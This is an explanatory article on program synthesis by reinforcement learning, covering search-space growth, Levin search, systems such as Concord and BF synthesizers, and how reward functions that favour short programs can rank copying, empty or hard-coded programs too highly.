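# Program synthesis by reinforcement learning with a preference for short programs

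## What program synthesis is and why length matters

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of computer programs that meet a stated requirement. A person supplies the requirement, often as a few example inputs with the desired outputs, and a machine searches for a program that satisfies it. For example, FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, finds a text-editing program from a few examples in a spreadsheet column, and large language models write code from a description. One way to run the search is reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and uses a numerical score to improve. The learner writes a program, a computer runs it, and the score goes up if the output is right. Some designers also give shorter programs a higher score.

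*Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018), a university lecture course, includes a small task that shows most of the difficulties. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8], a program should return [8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. One program that does this follows a general rule. It removes the first number, reverses the rest by calling itself, and puts the first number at the end. Another is a table with one entry, which returns the stored answer for this list and an empty list for any other input. On the new input [4, 9, 2], the rule returns [2, 9, 4] and the table returns an empty list. Passing tests by storing their answers is called hard-coding.

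The example list and its reversal make up the specification, which defines what the program must do. A specification can also be a logical formula, a set of tests, a description in English or even a slow program that already does the job. Examples are the easiest kind for a non-programmer to write, but they constrain the program the least. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, describes a user who wants "John Smith" to become "Smith, J." FlashFill's search space may hold millions of programs that fit this one example, and most of them do something the user did not intend.

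One remedy is to restrict the language. A domain-specific language is a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. Solar-Lezama's has six rules for making a list (sort a list, cut out a part of it, join two lists, call the program again, write the list [0], use the input) and four for making a number (the position of the first zero, the length of a list, zero, add one). The reversal program in it is

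`recursive(in[0 + 1, len(in)]) + in[0, 0]`

The only number this language can write directly into a list is zero, so a program can't hard-code the answer [8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. According to Solar-Lezama, the shortest program that matches the example in this language is the correct one. In Python or Haskell, infinitely many programs match the example.

In reinforcement learning terms, an episode is one attempt at writing a program for the same example. The program starts as a blank, and each action fills a gap with one of the rules, which may open further gaps. When no gaps remain, the computer runs the program on the example list, and the learner receives a reward, say 1 if the output matches and 0 if it does not. Almost every program earns 0, so the reward is called sparse. The policy is the learned function, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible next action.

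### How the number of candidates grows

If each step offers b choices and a program takes d steps, there are about b<sup>d</sup> programs to consider. The figure is approximate because some sequences of choices leave gaps in the program unfilled, and others produce different programs that do the same thing. For example, sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once.

The reversal program takes twelve steps. Seven choose among the six list rules and five among the four number rules, so there are 6<sup>7</sup> × 4<sup>5</sup>, or about 287 million, candidates, roughly what b = 5 and d = 12 would give. A computer that tests a million programs a second can test them all in about five minutes. For a program with twice as many choices of each kind, the number of candidates is squared, and the same computer would need about 2,600 years.

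There are two ways to reduce the number of candidates. The first is to make the solution shorter, which lowers d. Suppose the language had two more list rules, `first(list)` for the first entry and `rest(list)` for everything after it. Reversal becomes `recursive(rest(in)) + first(in)`, which takes six steps, each chosen from eight list rules. That makes 8<sup>6</sup>, or 262,144 candidates, about a thousandth of the earlier number, even though b went up. The gain depends on picking the right two routines, because a routine that the solution does not use raises b without lowering d.

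The second way is to improve the policy, which lowers the effective b. An untrained policy that picks rules uniformly writes the twelve-step program once in 287 million episodes on average. If training raises the probability of the right choice to one half at every step, the average falls to 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096 episodes, as if there were only two options each time. Because the probabilities multiply, a single step where the policy strongly favors a wrong choice can greatly increase the average. If eleven of the right choices have probability one half and the twelfth has probability one in a thousand, the average rises to about two million episodes.

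Real programs are much longer than this. Gulwani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the best system for superoptimization, the search for a shorter implementation of a given function, could explore a space of 10<sup>79</sup> programs. Such systems rule out large groups of candidates together instead of running each one. A system would have to explore a space of 10<sup>5943</sup> programs to find an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard routine for computing a file's digital fingerprint.

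### Two reasons to prefer short programs

One reason to prefer short programs, already contained in the search argument, is that a search finds them sooner. This follows from arithmetic for any method that builds programs piece by piece and has no better guidance, but it assumes that a short solution exists. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, point out that almost all possible problems have no short solution, and that practical computing depends on the comparatively few that do.

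The other reason is that, among programs that fit the examples, people expect the shorter ones to be right more often on new inputs. Their intuition is that a table that stores the examples grows with each one, while a general rule does not. This is a hypothesis. A theorem of learning theory bounds the error of short programs under certain conditions, but only held-out tests, which the learner was never scored on, can show whether brevity helps in a given system. A length preference may also speed up the search without improving results on new inputs.

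Stating the hypothesis exactly requires a measure of length. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable items, using −log₂ P bits for an item of probability P. One choice among four equally likely rules therefore takes 2 bits, and one among six takes 2.58. The reversal program takes 7 × 2.58 + 5 × 2, or about 28.1 bits. Its prior, the probability it has before anyone has looked at an example, is 2<sup>−28.1</sup>, which is again about one in 287 million. Each extra bit halves the prior, so preferring programs with shorter descriptions is equivalent to preferring programs with higher prior probability.

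We can use this measure to check when the rule is shorter than the table. Suppose the language can write any single digit into a list, where before it could write only zero. A program can then ignore its input and spell out the stored answer. For the eight-number example, this takes seven joins and eight one-digit lists, plus the choice of each digit, which comes to about 65 bits, compared with 28 for the rule. For a three-number example such as [1, 2, 3], the stored answer takes only 23 bits, so a learner with a strict preference for brevity would pick it over the rule. At four numbers, the stored answer takes 31 bits and the rule is again shorter. The preference therefore works against hard-coding only when the examples take more bits to store than the rule takes to write, so it is unlikely to help much with few or tiny examples.

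The measure also depends on the language. With `first` and `rest` available, the reversal program takes six choices of 3 bits each, or 18 bits, and behaves as before. The theoretical version of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Changing from one general-purpose language to another alters it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can be larger than an entire 28-bit program. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because no general method can tell which of the shorter candidates will ever stop running. A practical system therefore measures the length of the best program it has found, and a shorter one may exist.

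### From shortest programs to length penalties

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed assigning prior probabilities to sequences of symbols by the length of the inputs that make a universal computer produce them. Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed measuring information by the length of the shortest program, and published the idea in 1965. Neither idea was a usable search method, because a short program may run forever. In 1973 Leonid Levin dealt with this by counting running time as well as length. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes the procedure, which sets a time limit T, gives every program a share of T in proportion to its prior probability, and doubles T if none of them solves the problem. For a solution of l bits that runs for t steps, the total work is on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × t, so one more bit of length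 adds as much work as doubling the running time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, attributes this bound to Levin.

No other method beats this one by more than a constant factor as problems of one kind grow, but the constant contains 2<sup>l</sup>. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2<sup>500</sup> make no sense within this universe. In the list language above, a program of about 210 choices is enough to reach 2<sup>500</sup>.

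*Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996) brought Levin's search into reinforcement learning by applying it to mazes in which the agent cannot see where it is. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe one such maze, with 952 open squares and a shortest route of 127 steps. The agent could sense only whether the squares ahead of it and to its left and right were free. Its programs were built from a set of nine instructions, eight of the form "walk until a condition holds, then turn or carry on" and a jump for making loops. After about 97 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program with two nested loops that walks the shortest route. The program's prior probability was 2.65 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which corresponds to about 22 bits.

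For comparison, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each situation. Two versions with a limited view failed within a billion steps, as did random search. A version that was given its exact position needed about 695,000 steps on average, roughly 140 times fewer than Levin's search. The result is good evidence that searching for short programs can work when a task looks complicated but has a simple solution. It is weaker evidence for the search as a general method, because a person had chosen the instructions and they suited mazes unusually well.

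The same researchers then made the search adaptive. Whenever it found a solution, it raised the probability of the instructions in that solution, which is an early form of training a policy. In a second maze, plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find seven goals of increasing difficulty. The adaptive version, combined with a procedure for undoing changes that had not helped, needed about 405,000 steps, starting from uniform probabilities and using a tuned learning rate.

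The shortest program for one task is not always the best for a series of tasks, as one episode in that experiment shows. Learning from the shortest solution to the fifth goal shifted the probabilities so far towards that program that the search for the sixth slowed down. A slightly longer solution would have been better to learn from, because it was closer to what the sixth goal required. Later systems such as DreamCoder measure length over many tasks at once.

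Researchers in genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, became interested in length because of a practical problem. Zhang and Mühlenbein (1995) described how evolved programs may grow too big without generalising any better. The usual response is parsimony pressure, which deducts from a program's score for its size. Poli and McPhee (2014), in *Parsimony pressure made easy*, call it perhaps the simplest and most frequently used way to control the growth. The size of the deduction can be a matter of taste, but *MDL-Based Fitness Functions for Learning Parsimonious Programs* (1995) offers a principled way to set it, using a score derived from description length. The growth problem is weaker evidence than it seems for the second reason for brevity, because removing code that doesn't improve results on new inputs won't necessarily improve them either.

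*Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) reports better generalisation than earlier neural-network methods could achieve on the toy problems where a search was feasible. Large applications were still infeasible.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Plain enumeration tries programs in a fixed order and learns nothing from one task that would help with the next. A neural network can learn, and the direct way to teach it is supervised training, in which it learns to reproduce programs from the specifications they meet, but someone has to supply many such examples. A later lecture of *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2022) explains that reinforcement learning needs only an environment that scores what the learner does. For the list task, the environment is a few lines of code that run the program and compare two lists.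 It rewards any program that passes, including one shorter than anything a person has written.

The drawback is that the learner must succeed by chance before it has anything to learn from. With a reward of 1 or 0, an untrained policy succeeds on the list task once in 287 million episodes, or somewhat more often if other programs also pass. A length term does not remove this obstacle, because it ranks failed programs by size and not by how close they are to working. In a language with more constants, the first program to pass may well be the table.

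## Stating a programming task as states, actions and a correctness score

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states a learner can be in, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state comes next, and the reward. In the list-reversal task, the states were programs with gaps and the actions were grammar rules. A designer can choose different states, actions and rewards, but these choices affect each other. For example, the state can include the results of running an unfinished program only if unfinished programs can run.

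### What one action adds

The smallest possible action is to write one character. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write programs this way in BF, a minimal language with eight one-character commands. The commands move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell by one, read input, write output, and mark the start and end of a loop with brackets. Writing single characters is practical in BF because almost every string of commands is a valid program. The only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket, and they found that synthesis became easier when the interpreter ignored unmatched brackets. In most languages, few strings of characters run, so nearly every attempt would produce no output to score.

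A token is a larger unit, such as the whole word `while`. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) used a network to generate programs token by token in Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around a grid. They added a syntax checker that gives zero probability to any token that cannot legally come next. The checker guarantees valid programs, but it did not clearly produce more correct ones. With a million training programs, adding it changed the share of test tasks that the network's top program solved from 71.9% to 72.1%, presumably because the network had already learned the syntax. With only 10,000 training programs, the share fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. When a second network learned the checker from the same programs instead, the share was 17.0%, possibly because this checker also lowered the probability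 of tokens that were legal but unlikely.

*Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search* (Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung, 2018) treats a whole line of assembly code, such as `ADD f0 f1 f2`, as one action. AlphaDev, Google DeepMind's system for finding short sorting routines, also adds one instruction at a time. With two instructions and four variables, there are 2 × 4<sup>3</sup>, or 128, possible lines, which makes about 2.1 million three-line programs and 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> fifteen-line programs. Choosing the instruction and its three variables in separate actions would take four times as many steps and leave the number of programs unchanged. Larger actions therefore don't shrink the search, but they let the program run after each one. The drawback is that the number of options grows quickly with the language, and the 2018 system found fewer programs as the researchers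 allowed more instructions.

Using grammar rules as actions avoids syntax errors without a separate checker, as long as the learner can only pick rules that fit the gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues do this in their system Concord, described in *Program Synthesis using Deduction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The policy can pick any rule that fits one of the gaps, and the rule fills the first gap of its kind. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) also lets the learner choose the exact gap, and a rule that doesn't fit leaves the program unchanged. Choosing the gap makes it easier to settle the important parts first, but it gives the learner more options at every step and more routes to the same program. In either version, a program with gaps usually can't run.

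Another approach starts from a complete program and makes each action an edit, so later edits can repair earlier mistakes. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to choose edits that would make a program faster without changing what it does. Each candidate's score combined the errors in its output with its running time, so lower was better. The search accepted every edit that lowered the score and, to escape dead ends, some that raised it. On a test set of bit-manipulation programs, the best candidates' scores averaged 31.5% of the starting program's, compared with 53.7% when edits were drawn uniformly at random. A version that ignored the program it was editing reached 31.8%, so most of the gain came from learning which edits are useful in general.

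Edits suit superoptimization because there is a working program to start from. Without one, the learner has to start from a wrong program, and the score has to rank wrong programs against each other. The designer must also choose when editing stops, because a program can always be edited further, whereas filling gaps ends when none remain.

### What the state contains

The simplest state is the program text written so far, which is the network's only input in Abolafia and colleagues' system. They trained a separate network for each task, so the network got information about the task only through the score. Using text as the state takes little computation, because the program doesn't have to run until it is complete. But a small change in the text can completely change what the program does, and the network has to learn from examples how the two are related.

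An interpreter can supply the same information exactly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues run the program after each line and add the values of its variables to the state, alongside the target values and the program text. *Write, Execute, Assess* (Ellis, Nye and colleagues, 2019) leaves the text out of the state. Programs that give the same outputs on the examples then become one state, as Solar-Lezama explains. This leaves the learner less to learn, although programs that share a state may still behave differently on other inputs. Leaving out the text also removes information about the program's length, so a designer who wants to reward short programs may have to add the length to the state.

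*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) offers some evidence for including intermediate results in the state. Its tasks resemble ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring from a few examples how one colored grid turns into another. Ouellette trained networks on 14 tasks made of flips, shifts and recolorings, and tested them on seven that combined these operations in new ways. A search guided by a network that received the result of every instruction solved a median of 80% of the test cases within three minutes each. An earlier search without intermediate results solved about 43%, but it also used a different language, so the state may not explain the whole gap. Without a search, the network with intermediate results solved only 10%.

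### Ruling out partial programs by deduction

A program with gaps can't run, but it may still be possible to prove that no way of filling the gaps will work. Concord does this with a deduction engine. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a small language for lists and a single example, in which the input x is [65, 2, 73, 62, 78] and the output should be [143, 129, 213, 204, 345]. Suppose that the policy has written

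`add(reverse(x), take(x, N))`

where N is still a gap. The routine `add` sums two lists position by position, so they must be equally long. `reverse` returns five numbers. `take` returns the first N numbers of a list, and in the example's definition N is smaller than the length of the list, so it returns at most four. No choice of N can make the program work, and Concord ends the episode there.

To find such contradictions, Concord uses a short logical description of each routine, for example that the output of `take` is shorter than its input. It combines the descriptions of the routines in a partial program with the example, and the Z3 solver checks whether all these statements can be true together. The descriptions leave out much of what the routines do, so the engine lets some hopeless programs through, but more importantly, it never rejects a program that could still become a solution.

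The engine also rules out programs that the policy has not generated. Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own. Here the core includes the statement that `take` shortens its input. The routine `drop`, which removes the first N numbers, shortens its input too, so `add(reverse(x), drop(x, N))` must fail for the same reason.

Both programs then help to train the policy. The reward is 1 for a correct program, −1 for a finished program that is wrong or a partial one that the engine has ruled out, and 0 for an unfinished program that has not been ruled out. The standard policy update assumes that the policy generated its training programs, which is not true of the one with `drop`. Concord corrects for this by weighting the program by the probability that the current policy would generate it, divided by the probability of drawing it from the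 engine's list. In the paper's illustration, the solution is `add(reverse(x), sumUpTo(x))`, where `sumUpTo` computes running totals. For the second half of the program, the policy first gives `take` and `drop` a probability of 0.3 each and `sumUpTo` 0.1. After one failed attempt, the update lowers `take` and `drop` to 0.15 each and doubles `sumUpTo` to 0.2.

Chen and colleagues tested Concord on 100 list-processing tasks, with a limit of five minutes each. They compared it with two earlier systems, Neo and DeepCoder, which guide their search with a model that stays fixed during each task. Unlike DeepCoder, Neo also uses deduction.

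| System | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Concord | 82 |
| Concord, learning only from programs the policy wrote | 65 |
| Concord without deduction, rewarded by the share of examples passed | 65 |
| Concord without policy updates during the search | 56 |
| Concord starting from an untrained policy | 27 |
| Neo | 71 |
| DeepCoder | 32 |

On the tasks that Neo and all the pretrained versions of Concord solved, the full version of Concord took nine seconds on average and was 8.7 times as fast as Neo. Removing either the deduction engine or the policy updates makes Concord solve at least 17 fewer tasks, which is good evidence that the two help each other. Concord's lead over Neo is harder to interpret. Without policy updates, Concord solved 15 fewer tasks than Neo, so some of the learning makes up for a weaker search. Concord also runs three networks and stops when any of them finds a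 solution. Performance drops most when the policy starts untrained, so Concord depends heavily on prior supervised training on other tasks.

Deduction of this kind requires someone to write a logical description of every routine. Type checking needs less preparation, because many languages already have rules for which kinds of value can go where. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), most compilation failures come from type errors rather than syntax errors. The paper describes a method that checks each token a language model proposes and rejects it if no continuation would give a well-typed program. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) develops such a check for a language based on a core part of TypeScript. But a type checker doesn't use the examples, so it would accept many programs that Concord's engine rules out.

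### Writing code in an interactive interpreter

Ellis and colleagues built a system that writes a line of code, runs it in an interactive interpreter and uses the result to choose the next line. In one application, the system is given a picture and must write a program that draws it from circles and rectangles. A three-dimensional version uses spheres, cubes and cylinders. Each line either creates a shape or combines two existing ones, by joining them or cutting one out of the other. The state consists of the target and an image of every shape made so far.

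The reward is 1 if one of the shapes matches the target and 0 otherwise. For guidance before the end, the system also learns a value function, which estimates the probability that the policy will succeed from a given state. It trains this function on the policy's own attempts, using every state in a successful attempt as a positive example and every state in a failed one as a negative example. The system therefore learns from failed attempts even though they earn no reward. The policy starts with supervised training on randomly generated programs, and reinforcement learning then improves it.

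When the system gets a new task, it uses Sequential Monte Carlo to work on many partial programs at once. The policy adds a line to each program and the interpreter runs it. The system then draws a new set from these programs, with probabilities that depend on the value function, so that it copies promising programs and drops poor ones. This makes it less vulnerable to a single bad line, which would ruin a program that the policy wrote alone. If the system finds no solution, it starts again with twice as many programs, and repeats this until it finds one or reaches a two-minute limit.

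The researchers trained the system on scenes with up to 13 objects and tested it on scenes with up to 30 objects in two dimensions and 20 in three. A program counted as a success if the overlap between its drawing and the target was at least 90% of the area or volume they covered together. In three dimensions, where there are about 1.3 million possible lines at each step, the longest successful program had 19 lines, while no version of the system with a component removed produced one longer than three lines. The difference was much smaller in two dimensions, where the full system reached 22 lines and the best reduced version reached 19. These maximum lengths don't measure how often the system succeeded on programs that long.

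The second application was editing text from examples, as FlashFill does. The researchers had to change the language so that an unfinished program would produce something meaningful. They added to the state one string for finished output, another for the expression in progress, and marks that show where the next operation can apply. On 87 problems with names, dates, addresses and film reviews, the full system solved more tasks than earlier approaches while trying about a tenth as many steps. It had trained on programs of at most 30 actions, about eight on average, and regularly wrote programs of 40 or more actions, or over 350 bits. The printed examples are less complicated than their length suggests, because they spell out fixed text such as "date:" one character at a time.

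Running every partial program also takes time. In the drawing tasks, a version without the interpreter used its image network only once per program. Given enough time, it did about as well as versions that had the interpreter but lacked another component. The languages also have no loops or conditionals, which is a more basic limit. To support loops, the interpreter would have to produce a useful result for a loop whose body is unfinished, and the researchers left this for later work.

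Editing complete programs avoids the problem of unfinished code. Kapur, Jenner and Russell (2024), in *Diffusion On Syntax Trees For Program Synthesis*, trained a network to repair drawing programs. At each step, the network receives the target and the current picture, and replaces a small part of the program with another that the grammar allows. In the two-dimensional drawing language, the network needed fewer renderings to find a matching program than a modified version of Ellis and colleagues' method. It also worked in a language that arranges shapes in nested groups, where it is unclear how to draw a partial program. Both methods had only supervised training in this comparison, so it shows an advantage of edits but doesn't test whether they are easier to learn by reinforcement learning.

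### Scoring partly correct output

Ellis and colleagues could use a reward of 1 or 0 because their policy had already learned to write programs that sometimes work. An untrained policy learns almost nothing from such a reward. In the common training methods, the size of each change to the policy is proportional to the reward, so if a thousand attempts all earn 0, the reward changes none of the policy's probabilities. A program one character away from being correct scores the same as a random string. Concord's penalty of −1 discourages the policy from repeating a failure, but it too is the same however close the program came to being correct.

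Abolafia and colleagues therefore use a graded score, which compares the program's output with the target. If Q is the output, Q* the target and ∅ the empty list, the score on one test is

S(Q, Q*) = d(∅, Q*) − d(Q, Q*)

where d is a distance between two lists. For the positions that both lists have, d adds up the differences between the numbers. It then adds a fixed charge B for each missing or extra number. B is the number of different values that a position can hold, normally 256. The researchers call the first part a Hamming distance, a term that usually means a count of the positions that differ. They use the size of the differences because BF changes numbers one step at a time, so the size indicates how many steps are missing.

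For example, a reversal program should turn the input [4, 9, 2] into [2, 9, 4]. If B is 10, the empty list is at distance 30 from this target because it is missing three numbers.

| Output | Sum of differences | Charge for missing or extra numbers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| [2, 5] | 4 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| [2, 9, 4] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| [2, 9, 4, 4] | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
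| [4, 9, 2] | 4 | 0 | 4 | 26 |

The output [2, 5] has the first number right, the second wrong and the third missing, and it scores about half of the maximum. It would get 0 under an all-or-nothing score. The score can also be negative. A program always scores lower than one that prints nothing if it prints more than twice as many numbers as it should.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the graded score. The output [4, 9, 2] is identical to the input, so a program that only copies its input earns 26 points out of 30. The numbers in this example are close together, but copying random numbers would still earn around two thirds of the maximum, because two unrelated numbers differ by about a third of B on average. Rewarding copying may be useful at first, because a reversal program also has to read and print every number. But a learner can get stuck on the copying program if every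 small change to it lowers the score.

The reward for a program is the sum of its scores on all tests, scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1, plus a bonus for brevity in some experiments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the target, so an output of 100 for a target of 200 has the same error as an output of 1 for a target of 2. This is useful if the targets differ greatly in size. Their formula divides by the target, so it needs an exception for targets of zero.

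They also tested how well their score could guide a search on its own. Adding the highest-scoring line at every step solved about 30% of their randomly generated tasks. In the other 70%, the search had to explore lines that scored lower at first.

### Choosing the tests

The score also depends on which inputs the program runs on. For list reversal, Abolafia and colleagues tried four ways of choosing them:

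- one random list of random length
- five random lists of random length
- five random lists with lengths from 1 to 5
- five fixed lists with lengths from 1 to 5

Only the fixed lists led to a solution. Random lists of the same lengths did not, so keeping the lists the same was probably what mattered. When the tests change, a poor program given easy lists can score higher than a better one given hard lists. A larger number of random lists might average this out, but the researchers report results for no more than five, and only for this task.

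When the tests are fixed, a program can more easily pass them without solving the task. Most tasks in the main experiments had 16 tests. One task was to print the first number in a list once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, but the program that the system found is correct only for lists of up to six numbers. The researchers used further held-out tests, for a total of 1,000 per task, to detect such cases. Sometimes the tests can cover every possible input. One task was a function of three true-or-false values, which have only eight combinations, so a program that stored all eight answers would be correct.

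A designer can also score a program on an example that the policy does not receive. In the Karel experiments, Bunel and colleagues gave the policy five examples of each task, but a program earned a reward of 1 only if it also passed a sixth, and otherwise earned nothing. They chose examples that together exercised every conditional in the original program. Designers face the same choices when unit tests provide the reward for a large language model that writes code.

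If the specification is a logical formula, a solver can replace the tests. Parsert and Polgreen (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Data-Generation for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its result must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The solver checks this for all values of x and y, which rules out hard-coding, but the result is again only pass or fail. To score intermediate states as well, Parsert and Polgreen train a value function with a target of 0.9<sup>D</sup> for a state D steps from the solution on a successful path, and 0 for states on failed paths. A state three steps from the solution gets about 0.73. With several rounds of search and training, the share of test problems solved rose from 34.7% to 60.9%.

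A language with loops also needs a time limit, because a program that never stops would hold up training. Abolafia and colleagues stop a program after 5,000 steps and give it a negative reward. The limit can exclude correct but slow programs. BF programs often have to count down to zero one step at a time, so large numbers in the input can use up thousands of steps. For some tasks, the researchers therefore used a smaller range of numbers to make timeouts less likely.

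## Adding a preference for shorter programs to the reward

A correctness score alone gives a 90-character solution the same reward as an 11-character one. To make the reward favor the shorter program, a designer adds a length term. The table lists six forms, where s is the correctness score (1 for a perfect program), e is the error, n is the program's length, N is the maximum length allowed, and a, b and λ are constants the designer sets.

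| Form | Formula | Price of one more unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | s + λ(1 − n/N) | λ/N |
| Bonus on success only | s, plus 1 − n/N if all tests pass | 1/N for correct programs, nothing for others |
| Ratio | a / (be + n) | high for short programs, low for long ones |
| Weighted cost (lower is better) | e + λn | λ |
| Log prior | log P(examples given program) + log P(program) | the description length of the added symbol |
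| Tie-break | compare s first, and n only if s is equal | nothing unless the scores tie |

The reward has to rank finished programs and guide the learner from its first useless attempts to a solution. A formula that ranks solutions sensibly can still make the learner less likely to find them.

### A bonus for any short program

Abolafia and colleagues add 1 − n/N to the score when programs can vary in length. Suppose that a perfect program scores 1 and the limit is 100 characters. For list reversal, the rewards then look like this:

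| Program | Score | Length | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Promising attempt | 0.30 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Copies its input | 0.67 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.62 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 11 | 0.89 | 1.89 |

The empty program gets a higher reward than the promising attempt. A failed program of n characters must score above n/100 to beat the empty one, and an untrained policy's programs rarely do. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to stop before writing any code. Once it does this in 99% of episodes, it has little chance of ever finding the program with a reward of 1.89.

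The bonus can also give an incorrect program a higher reward than a correct one. The copying program, `,[.,]` in BF, earns more than any correct program of 39 characters or longer.

Training doesn't always collapse in this way. In separate runs with the bonus, Abolafia and colleagues found programs for 17 of their 26 tasks, including an 11-character one for list reversal, although some of these programs passed only the training tests. Giving more weight to a term that keeps the policy's choices random probably helped. Training partly on the ten best distinct programs found so far probably helped too, because the empty program could fill only one of the ten places.

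These runs can't isolate the effect of the bonus because they also used different training settings and a limit of 500 million programs per task, 25 times the usual number. They solved one task that the same training method had failed to solve in all 25 earlier runs, but they didn't solve another for which it had found programs that passed the training tests in 22 of 25 runs.

### Avoiding the collapse

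The simplest remedy is a smaller weight. With λ = 0.1, the five programs in the table earn 0.10, 0.36, 0.76, 1.06 and 1.09, which ranks them correctly. A correct program always earns more than a failing one if λ is smaller than the gap between a perfect score and the best failing score. But the two correct programs now differ by only 0.03, which random variation in training can easily hide.

Genetic programming has the same difficulty. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), a large weight produces extremely small but inaccurate programs, and a very small weight has no effect. The survey also reports that a constant weight only partly controls average program size, and describes a method that recalculates the weight during the run.

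In reinforcement learning, a designer can similarly anneal λ, starting it at zero and raising it once the learner finds solutions. If the system stores its best programs, it has to rescore them whenever λ changes, or it will compare rewards computed with different values of λ. Annealing can also come too late, when the policy has settled on a long solution and no longer generates other programs.

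Giving the bonus only when all tests pass removes the trap without a weight to tune. The empty program earns 0, the promising attempt 0.30 and the copying program 0.67, while the correct programs still earn 1.60 and 1.89. But the learner gets no guidance about length until its first success. A failed program that earns 0.30 would earn the same with 10 characters or 90, so the policy can drift towards long programs that are slow to run and hard to repair. The length term therefore does nothing to speed up the search for a first solution, which was one of the two reasons for wanting it. A short hard-coded program also gets the full bonus, because it passes the tests too.

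A compromise is to multiply the score by 2 − n/N. The empty program still earns 0. The promising attempt earns 0.48, or 0.36 if it is 80 characters long, so the reward still favors shorter attempts. However, the copying program earns 1.30, which is more than a correct program of 71 characters earns.

### Dividing by error plus length

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a reward after each line of assembly code:

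reward = 100 / (5 × mean relative error + number of lines so far)

Dividing keeps the reward near zero when the error is very large. A one-line program whose outputs are off by 40% on average gets 100 / (2 + 1), or 33. A correct four-line program gets 100 / (0 + 4), or 25, for its last line. The ratio ranks programs in the same order as a penalty equal to a weighted sum of error and length, with one line counting as much as 20 percentage points of error. Unlike with that penalty, each added line changes the reward by less than the one before. For a correct program, going from one line to two lowers the reward from 100 to 50, while going from nine to ten lowers it only from 11.1 to 10.

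However, the learner maximises the sum of the rewards over all lines, rather than a single step's reward, with each later reward counting 1% less than the one before. Suppose that the correct program has an error of 100% after each of its first three lines. Its four rewards are 16.7, 14.3, 12.5 and 25, which add up to about 67 after discounting, twice what the one-line program earns if it stops there. But every step's reward is positive, so any extra line raises the total. If the one-line program continues with three lines that change nothing, it earns 33.3, 25, 20 and 16.7, or about 94 after discounting. The sum therefore favours getting close early and then adding more lines, which is the opposite of a preference for short programs.

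For a related reason, the search can stop at a wrong program. In these experiments, the researchers knew the length of a correct program for each task, and the search ended when a candidate's step reward reached the reward for correct output at that length. For a four-line task, this threshold is 25, and the wrong one-line program exceeds it with a reward of 33. For a ten-line task, even a one-line program with an error of 180% would reach the threshold. An implementation needs a separate check that the error is zero. Without one, the reported success rates could count wrong programs as successes.

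### Deriving the weight from probabilities

Every weighted cost contains a judgement about how many errors one unit of length is worth. Bayes' rule provides a way to calculate it. The probability of a program given the examples is proportional to the probability of the examples given the program, multiplied by the program's prior. Taking −log₂ of both factors turns the product into a sum:

cost = bits to describe the program + bits to describe the examples, given the program

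The program with the lowest cost is the most probable one. One part of the cost is the program's description length. The other part is small if the program predicts the examples, and it grows with every mistake by an amount that depends on how often the examples are wrong.

For instance, in a language with 16 equally likely symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits. Suppose that 1% of the examples contain an error, and that a wrong output is equally likely to be any of ten values. An output that differs from the program's then has probability 0.001, compared with 0.99 for one that matches, a ratio of about 2<sup>10</sup>. Each example the program gets wrong therefore takes about 10 more bits to encode than one it gets right. Adding a special case of five symbols lengthens the program by 20 bits, which is about what fixing two examples removes, so it reduces the total only if it fixes at least three.

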